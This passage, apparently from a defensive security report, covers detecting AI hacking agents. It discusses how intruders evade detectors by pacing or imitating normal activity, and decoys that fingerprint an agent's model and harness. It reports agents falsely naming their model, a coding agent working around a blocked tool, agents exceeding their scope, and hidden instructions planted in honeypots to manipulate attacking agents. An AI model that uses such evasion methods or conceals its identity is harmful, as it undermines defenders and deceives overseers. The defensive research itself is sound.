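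Other differences favor the intruder. The law assumes that the observer knows the background exactly, but normal activity changes. An intruder also doesn't need to send as much as possible. If it can reach its goal in five ordinary-looking steps, a limit of eight doesn't stop it. The law also doesn't hold for every kind of communication. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) cites work on queues in which a sender can hide information at a steady rate indefinitely.

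### Imitating normal activity

An intruder can also try to make its actions resemble normal ones. Wagner and Soto showed in 2002 that this could defeat detectors based on system-call sequences. Similar attacks in later research, including 2023 work on provenance detectors, also reduced detection.

Imitation has limits because the intruder still has to reach its goal while resembling a particular account or program in every respect that the defender measures. *Whetstones* (Luo, 2026) combined five statistical measures of behavior and detected 93% of the activity of a program that adjusted its timing to the machine it was on, although a later variant escaped detection. The best defenses against imitation are largely the same as those against pacing, because both make each event less informative by itself.

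### Defenses that work at any pace

A defender can keep a small amount of information about each account for a long time. Storing one CUSUM score per account for each of 50 event types takes 500,000 numbers for 10,000 accounts, or about 4 megabytes. UNICORN's long-run sketches and KAIROS's linked time windows do something similar for provenance graphs.

Scores for separate accounts don't help if the intruder changes accounts, so the defender also needs to follow causal paths. Long pauses can break these paths. For example, if an intruder schedules a program to start two weeks later, the operating system records that the scheduler started it, so the second phase of the intrusion may appear unrelated to the first. Commander, the cross-machine detector by Liu and colleagues, reconnects the phases by finding such ways of keeping access. It also detects unusual logins, hijacked sessions and forwarded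 network connections, which helps it follow one identity from machine to machine. On recordings of staged attacks based on MITRE's emulation plans, it outperformed a commercial system and a set of open-source rules.

Combining several independent measurements can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. If an intrusion is 1.1 standard deviations above normal in each of 16 independent measurements, the combined result is 4.4 standard deviations above normal (1.1 × √16). An intruder that imitates normal login times may still contact unusual machines or read unusual files. Measurements that share a log or a baseline add much less evidence.

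Sensors must also be hard to compromise together. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) shows that a single compromised sensor can ruin a CUSUM that pools data from all the sensors. It instead runs CUSUM separately on each sensor and acts only when a second one raises an alarm. This protects against one compromised sensor, but it delays the response and fails if only one uncompromised sensor can detect the intrusion.

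Attacks by current agents can already look like normal activity. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 exercises in which agents attacked practice networks defended by another agent. In eight of the ten exercises on a company network, the attackers used default credentials to take over the defender's tool for managing machines, so their commands looked like legitimate administration.

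Random checks make an intruder more likely to be caught the longer it stays. A check might compare a machine with a clean copy or ask employees to confirm their recent logins. Suppose each account has a 5% chance of being checked on any day, and a check exposes the intruder half the time. The chance of discovery is then about 53% over 30 days and 90% over 90 days, however few actions the intruder takes. An intruder could prepare more easily for a fixed monthly check. Some industrial control systems use a related method, in which the controller adds a random signal to its commands and checks for the expected traces of that signal in the system's response. *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Physical Watermarking* (2021) applies CUSUM to this check.

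Defenders can also use decoys and limits on what an account can do, which work however slowly an intruder moves. With a limit of 1,000 customer records an hour, stealing a million records through a single account would take about six weeks. With a limit of 5,000 a month, and a second person's approval required for more, it would take almost 17 years.

In the experiments by Balassone and colleagues, such limits mattered more than quick detection. The attackers compromised between 2 and 12 machines in every exercise on the company network, including one in which the defender noticed them after 8 minutes but lost every machine. On a second network, with strict barriers between its parts, they took over no machines while a defender was active. One attacker there made more than 80,000 password guesses without being noticed but gained nothing. The two networks differed in other ways, so the barriers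 may not explain the whole result, but working slowly wouldn't get an intruder through a barrier that has no opening.

### What delay costs the intruder

A slow intruder depends on conditions that may change before it finishes. Stolen passwords expire, administrators install patches, and companies replace machines. After a long pause, the intruder has to check what still works, and each check risks a mistake, such as a failed login. In the exercises by Balassone and colleagues, changing the default credentials on security tools helped more than any other defensive action.

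If an intruder has a 2% chance each day of losing its access, it has a 98% chance of keeping access for one day, 55% for 30 days and 2.6% for 180 days. An intruder with several ways into the network would have better odds of keeping access.

Barriers inside a network increase the work an intruder has to do, so spreading that work out to avoid detection takes longer. Balassone and colleagues cite earlier tests in which an agent needed about 4 hours to take over the company network and 48 hours to take over the one with strict barriers, with nobody defending either. At one hour of work a day, the takeovers would last about 4 days and 48 days.

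These drawbacks matter less to an operator who can run many intrusions at once. The model does no work while an agent waits, so waiting costs almost nothing. Active work is cheap too. In *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026), agents' attempts at small hacking tasks cost between $0.25 and $0.71 each on average, depending on the model. If each of 1,000 intrusions has a 2.6% chance of lasting 180 days, about 26 will last that long. An extortion group might be satisfied with any 26 victims, but a spy who needs information from one particular company would still have only a 2.6% chance of staying in its network that long.

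Running many slow intrusions also gives defenders more chances to discover the whole campaign. If each of 1,000 victims has a 0.1% chance of discovering its intruder on a given day, there is a 63% chance each day that at least one will. That discovery helps the other victims only if the intrusions share something recognizable and the victim tells them in time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that existing organizations for sharing such information are often divided by industry and country. They propose a global exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others could combine evidence about agents' attacks. Moving slowly therefore limits an agent's success against any single target, but it limits an operator with many targets much less unless defenders share what they find.

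### Do current agents pace themselves?

The available evidence suggests that agents rarely slow down or imitate normal activity unless someone makes them. Balassone and colleagues instructed their attackers, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, to behave like five known hacking groups, including one known for staying hidden for long periods. All of them still scanned the network and guessed passwords. The defender noticed the attacks it detected within 8 minutes to about 2 hours, usually because of the scanning and password guessing. However, each attack lasted only about five and a half hours, so the agents could not have spread their work over days.

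Dawson and Wood tested eight models on 14 hacking tasks without mentioning stealth in the instructions. A panel of three language models judged whether each agent had avoided revealing itself. Even the best model completed the task discreetly in only 54% of its runs. In one task, the target limited the rate of requests, so a careful agent would have slowed down. Agents completed this task in 21% of runs, and the judges rated none of those runs as discreet. One model repeatedly reminded itself to be careful, but only to save its remaining requests while it looked for ways around the limit.

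This is only weak evidence about pacing. The test software stopped any command after 30 seconds, but some limits required a 60-second wait, which made waiting awkward. Dawson and Wood didn't measure whether agents avoid regular timing, and the judges' opinions don't show what a real detector would have flagged.

Speed may not clearly distinguish an agent from a human, even when the agent isn't deliberately slowing down. Faisal reports that Unit 42 measured a median gap of 23.9 seconds between commands while a human was in control. The agent in the 140-minute campaign averaged 10.5 seconds. A median and an average aren't directly comparable, but the difference is small enough that a modest slowdown could remove it.

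An operator could also build pauses into the harness, and then the model's own habits would matter little. A tester can simulate this without waiting months by spreading the events of a recorded intrusion over several weeks of stored harmless logs. This test favors the intruder, because no credentials expire and no systems change during the pauses, but it would show how much a detector depends on the intruder moving quickly.

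## Using decoys to draw out identifying behavior

A decoy is a false machine, service, file or credential that legitimate users have almost no reason to touch. A single contact is strong evidence of an intrusion, even if the intruder works slowly or imitates an administrator. The defender also controls everything the decoy does, and can design it to reveal what is attacking, such as which language model an agent uses.

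### Why one contact can be enough

An intruder's chance of touching a decoy depends on how much of the network it explores, not on how fast. Suppose 2% of the machines on a network are decoys. An intruder that connects to 50 machines at random has a 64% chance of reaching at least one decoy (1 − 0.98^50), whether this takes an hour or six months. An intruder that needs only five machines has a 10% chance. Decoys therefore work best against intruders that have to search, as most of the agents in the recorded intrusions did, and worst against an intruder that has a valid account and already knows which machine it wants.

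Placing decoys well can improve these odds more than adding more of them. In the earlier web server example, the intruder reads a file containing a database password. Suppose the defender adds three false passwords to that file. If the intruder can't tell them from the real one and picks at random, it will try a false one first 75% of the time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that false credentials are especially hard to recognize, because an attacker can't test one without using it.

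If each machine holds a different false credential, the one an intruder uses also shows which machine it came from. This helps where a provenance graph would fail to trace a stolen cloud credential.

Experiments with people support the use of decoys. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which 120 professional testers explored a network containing decoys, and all of them interacted with the decoys, even those who had been warned. Ferguson-Walter (2022) summarizes a series of such experiments and reports that decoys slowed and confused experienced testers and set off alerts. But Ferguson-Walter attributes these effects to human limitations, so they may not apply equally to agents. Tracebit, which sells decoys, argues that agents run into them because they touch resources indiscriminately by default.

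### Where false alarms still arise

Harmless activity can set off false alarms. Vulnerability scanners connect to every address they can reach, backup software reads every file, and a curious employee may open a folder called "passwords". A company's own agent may also try a decoy credential it finds while diagnosing a fault, or connect automatically to a decoy service listed in its configuration file. Sophos, a security company, recorded a harmless coding agent that switched to another download tool when a security rule blocked its first choice. An agent that works around obstacles in this way is more likely to come across a decoy.

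The defender can avoid many of these alarms by choosing what counts as contact. Backup software will read a file containing a false password but would not normally log in with it, so the login is a better trigger than the read. Similarly, listing the tools a decoy service offers is weaker evidence than using one of them. The defender can also make a narrow exception for a known scanner.

Even with these precautions, most alerts from decoys may be false when intrusions are rare. If 40 decoys each attract one harmless contact a year, they produce 40 false alerts and perhaps one true one. That is still less than one alert a week, which a team can easily investigate.

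An alert about an authorized agent may also reveal a real problem. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys outside the permitted scope of every agent a company runs, so that any agent that touches one has exceeded its scope. An attacker may have redirected the agent, an employee may have reconfigured it, or it may have drifted from its task.

### The first decoys for language-model agents

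In 1986, Clifford Stoll used a decoy to track a hacker who had broken into Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Honeypots (decoy systems) aimed at language-model agents appeared in late 2024. Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, modified Cowrie, an open-source program that imitates a server accepting remote logins. They added hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a conventional script would ignore, and measured how quickly each visitor responded.

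By early 2026, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, this honeypot had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts but only 14 possible agents, three of which both methods confirmed. These counts are weak evidence of how common agents are today, because most of the traffic was probably opportunistic scanning and agents that ignored the instructions could have escaped notice. Automated scans constantly reach decoys on the open internet, so contact with one is much weaker evidence of a serious intrusion than contact with a decoy inside a network.

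Other researchers used hidden instructions to disrupt attacking agents. Tracebit has tested a newer version, covered in Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). A short text in the decoy triggers the attacking model's safeguards, so it refuses to continue. This could stop an agent before anyone reads the alert, but it probably won't work on a model with its safeguards removed.

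### Services that require revealing answers

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys that offer something an attacking agent wants, but only after the agent provides information that helps identify its model. The title refers to a biblical story in which people's pronunciation of one word revealed where they came from. The paper assumes that the defender can observe only the requests and commands that reach the decoy, not the agent's reasoning or software.

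One decoy imitates a server that provides tools to AI agents and holds keys for installing software at electrical substations. To open a session, a client must state which model it runs. The server then requests an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note before it releases the false keys. These requests look plausible because many companies require written records before a change.

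This gives the defender the name the agent declares and behavioral evidence from the way it writes. A declared name can identify a model that the defender has never studied, but it may be false. In 32% of runs, agents gave at least one false name without being told to, often that of a retired model. The first name an agent gave was correct in 76% of runs. Skipping common false names and placeholders raised accuracy to 89%.

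To identify a model from its writing, the researchers' program counts sequences of two to five characters within words and gives less weight to common ones. It averages the results over all the texts from one attack and chooses the known model whose average is closest. A defender can add a new model from a few sample attacks without retraining the program.

The tests covered 15 models and seven tasks, such as gaining access or collecting credentials. Most runs used one of three harnesses. To check whether the writing classifier worked under new conditions, the researchers trained it without one task or harness and tested it on the one left out. The table shows how often each method identified the correct model. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

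| Decoy | Evidence | Familiar conditions | New task | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server | Declared name | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Tool server | Writing | 45% | 36% | 41% |
| Tool server | Both | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Change-request service | Declared name | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Change-request service | Writing | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| Change-request service | Both | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Remote-login server | Declared name | 84% | 84% | 84% |

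Most of the 90% accuracy comes from agents naming themselves. Their writing adds only two or three percentage points, though by itself it is five to eight times as accurate as guessing. New tasks and harnesses made little difference to the combined result, partly because the rule for declared names needs no training.

The researchers did not hold out any models in the same way. They also refined the decoys by repeatedly testing them on five of the 15 models, so the writing classifier may do worse on models that weren't used to refine them.

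### Identifying the harness

Another decoy identifies the harness without requesting any information. It imitates a system for updating a group of machines and records how the harness handles ordinary events. For example, harnesses differ in whether they hide part of a password before the model reads it, how long they let a slow command run, and whether they run several commands at once. These differences come mainly from the harness's code, so the choice of model affects them less.

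The decoy correctly identified the harness in 92% of runs across four harnesses, ranging from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code. The researchers wrote the rules from the harnesses' source code before running the attacks, which makes the result more convincing. But about half of the correct identifications relied on weaker clues that could also have come from the model's choices. Claude Code ran with only one model, so its result may partly reflect that model's behavior. Very short visits sometimes produced too little evidence to identify the harness.

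### When agents conceal their identity

Pasquini and colleagues also instructed six models to give a false name, which the agents did in 92% of runs. The accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%, and the accuracy of the combined method also fell to 8% because it accepted any valid name. The writing classifier's accuracy fell only from 81% to 77%, but this was a fairly easy test for it because it had already seen the same models, harnesses and task.

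The researchers restored most of the lost accuracy by accepting a declared name only if they had writing samples from that model, and otherwise identifying the model from its writing. This raised accuracy from 8% to 79% without reducing it for honest agents. A more cautious defender could compare every declared name with the writing and record any conflict as "unknown", but that would also discard many true names, because the writing classifier is often wrong.

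### Why high accuracy may not carry over to real attackers

Trace, a method by Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026), identifies an agent's model family from the shell commands the agent runs on a decoy. According to Pasquini and colleagues, Trace named the correct family in 98% of sessions. However, it had to choose among only seven models, one from each family, all attacking the same practice target. The training and test sessions also took place under the same conditions, so the classifier may have learned how each model solves one exercise. The gap between 98% and the 36–54% for writing probably reflects these easier conditions as much as any advantage of shell commands.

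In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) told six older models apart with 96% accuracy by causing errors and observing how each model tried to fix them. Accuracy was only 77% when they counted the types of repair but ignored their order. However, their test relies on an examiner who tells the agent to copy a difficult piece of text, which a decoy can't do with an attacker, and who can repeat the test up to 50 times. The study also kept the surrounding software fixed and left tests on unfamiliar models to future work.

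All these accuracy figures come from closed-set tests, in which the right answer is always one of the known models. A real attacker may use a model the defender has never seen, and a closed-set classifier will still name one of the known models. Suppose 30% of attacks use unknown models and the classifier is 90% accurate on known ones. It will name the right model in only 63% of attacks (0.7 × 0.9) and a wrong one in the rest. The defender usually doesn't know what share of attacks use unknown models, and so can't calculate the real accuracy.

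Recognizing that a model is unknown is harder than identifying a known one. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tried to identify 14 models from their clicks, scrolling and timing on websites. With a single harness, the F1 score for individual models reached 96%. When they left one model out of training and tried to flag it as unknown, most AUROC scores were above 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and the highest was 0.84. The model that was easiest to identify when included in training scored below chance on three of the four sets of tasks when it was left out.

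In the same study, changing the harness reduced identification accuracy almost to chance, but training on both harnesses restored most of it. The writing classifier in *Say Shibboleth* generalized better to new harnesses, perhaps because the model determines the wording, while the harness affects the timing of clicks.

Decoys can sometimes identify unknown models when the agent states what it is running. In a small deployment on the internet, one of Pasquini and colleagues' decoys identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in their tests. This works only when the agent tells the truth.

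### Identifying a model does not show intent

The agents that Lugoloobi and colleagues identified were answering questions and shopping. *FP-Agent* (2026) used typing, scrolling and mouse movements to distinguish seven browsing agents from people and from each other while they booked flights, shopped and took part in a forum. These methods identify harmless agents as readily as malicious ones. Learning which model an agent uses should raise suspicion only if intruders use that model more often than legitimate agents do.

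The name doesn't identify the operator either, because many people can use the same model and harness. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) also advises investigators not to rule out that a model caused harm without an attack. Evidence of malicious intent has to come from what the agent did, such as using a decoy password to copy data it had no permission to read.

Identifying the model and harness is still useful once an intrusion is clear. An unusual combination of the two can help defenders link incidents at different organizations. If the model is commercial, defenders also learn which provider might have records of the attack. They can also test their own detectors against the same model and harness.

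### Agents that recognize decoys

Agents can also learn to spot decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test of Rouxii, a hacking agent, which identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when given specific clues and in 19% without them. Widely used decoys with default settings are therefore likely to lose much of their value. The test is weaker evidence about false passwords, or about decoys that a defender builds for one network.

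*SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell et al., 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, describes how often honeypots keep their default settings. One study it cites used 20 signatures to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet. In other work, changing the default files, network services and welcome messages made honeypots significantly harder to recognize.

Hidden instructions can also reveal to an agent that a server is a decoy. Pasquini and colleagues compared their tool server with versions that used hidden instructions to ask for the model's name. The tool server obtained the true name in 14 of 15 runs, while the hidden instructions never did in 30 runs. The agents recognized the instructions as attempted manipulation, and in 12 of 21 runs they concluded during the attack that the server was a trap. The researchers excluded 20 runs from this comparison because the agents had found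 a machine name containing the word "trap".

Suspicion can also help the defender, because an agent that expects decoys may avoid real systems. In Tracebit's own tests, suggesting to an attacking agent that decoys might be present reduced its rate of complete takeovers from 20% to 3%. Even so, 90% of organizations prefer not to reveal that they use decoys, according to *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, an Infosecurity Magazine article on trials by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A reasonable compromise is to announce that a network contains decoys but keep their locations and types secret.

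### Placement and upkeep

A decoy inside a network belongs where an intruder would look but staff wouldn't. Defenders can use an attack graph to find such places, including next to real credentials that many attack routes require. The decoy must not share credentials or have unrestricted network access to real systems, because an intruder could then use it to reach those systems.

Bridges and colleagues describe a range of decoys, from simple imitations, which are cheap and fairly safe but easy to recognize, to real systems, which are more convincing but riskier and harder to maintain. Language models can generate realistic responses at a lower cost. Bridges and colleagues consider decoys that use language models best suited to attacking agents, because simple scripts don't justify the expense and skilled humans are likely to notice mistakes.

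Decoys also need updating as the network changes and attackers learn about them. Pasquini and colleagues use a model to design new decoys, have agents attack them, and then ask the agents whether they suspected a trap. Defenders can run similar tests, and should touch each decoy periodically to check that the alert reaches someone. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and 'cyber deception' tactics* warns that decoys can create a false sense of security. A decoy that raises no alert doesn't show that a network is free of intruders, particularly if the decoy is badly placed or its alert no longer works.

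### Shared agent honeypots

A single organization may see few agents, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose combining data from many honeypots designed for agents. The combined data could show which models and harnesses attackers use, how their abilities change, and whether separate incidents belong to one campaign. They recommend that governments and philanthropists fund the research, that existing honeypot operators start recording agent activity, and that governments help create a market by becoming early customers.

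Large networks of decoys are already feasible. Amazon's MadPot has tens of thousands of sensors. The NCSC plans at least 5,000 decoy systems on the UK internet, 20,000 inside private networks and 200,000 in cloud environments, along with two million false files, credentials and similar items. Neither network is specifically for agents, but their operators could add tests like those in *Say Shibboleth* to some decoys.

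Shared data can also spread mistakes. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe attackers who fed the addresses of legitimate security companies into research honeypots, which led other organizations to block those companies. Participants should therefore check shared evidence before using it to block anything automatically. If organizations all used identical decoys, someone could add a way of recognizing them to a popular agent framework, and all its users would have it. Organizations can reduce this risk by sharing their findings and methods but varying their decoys.
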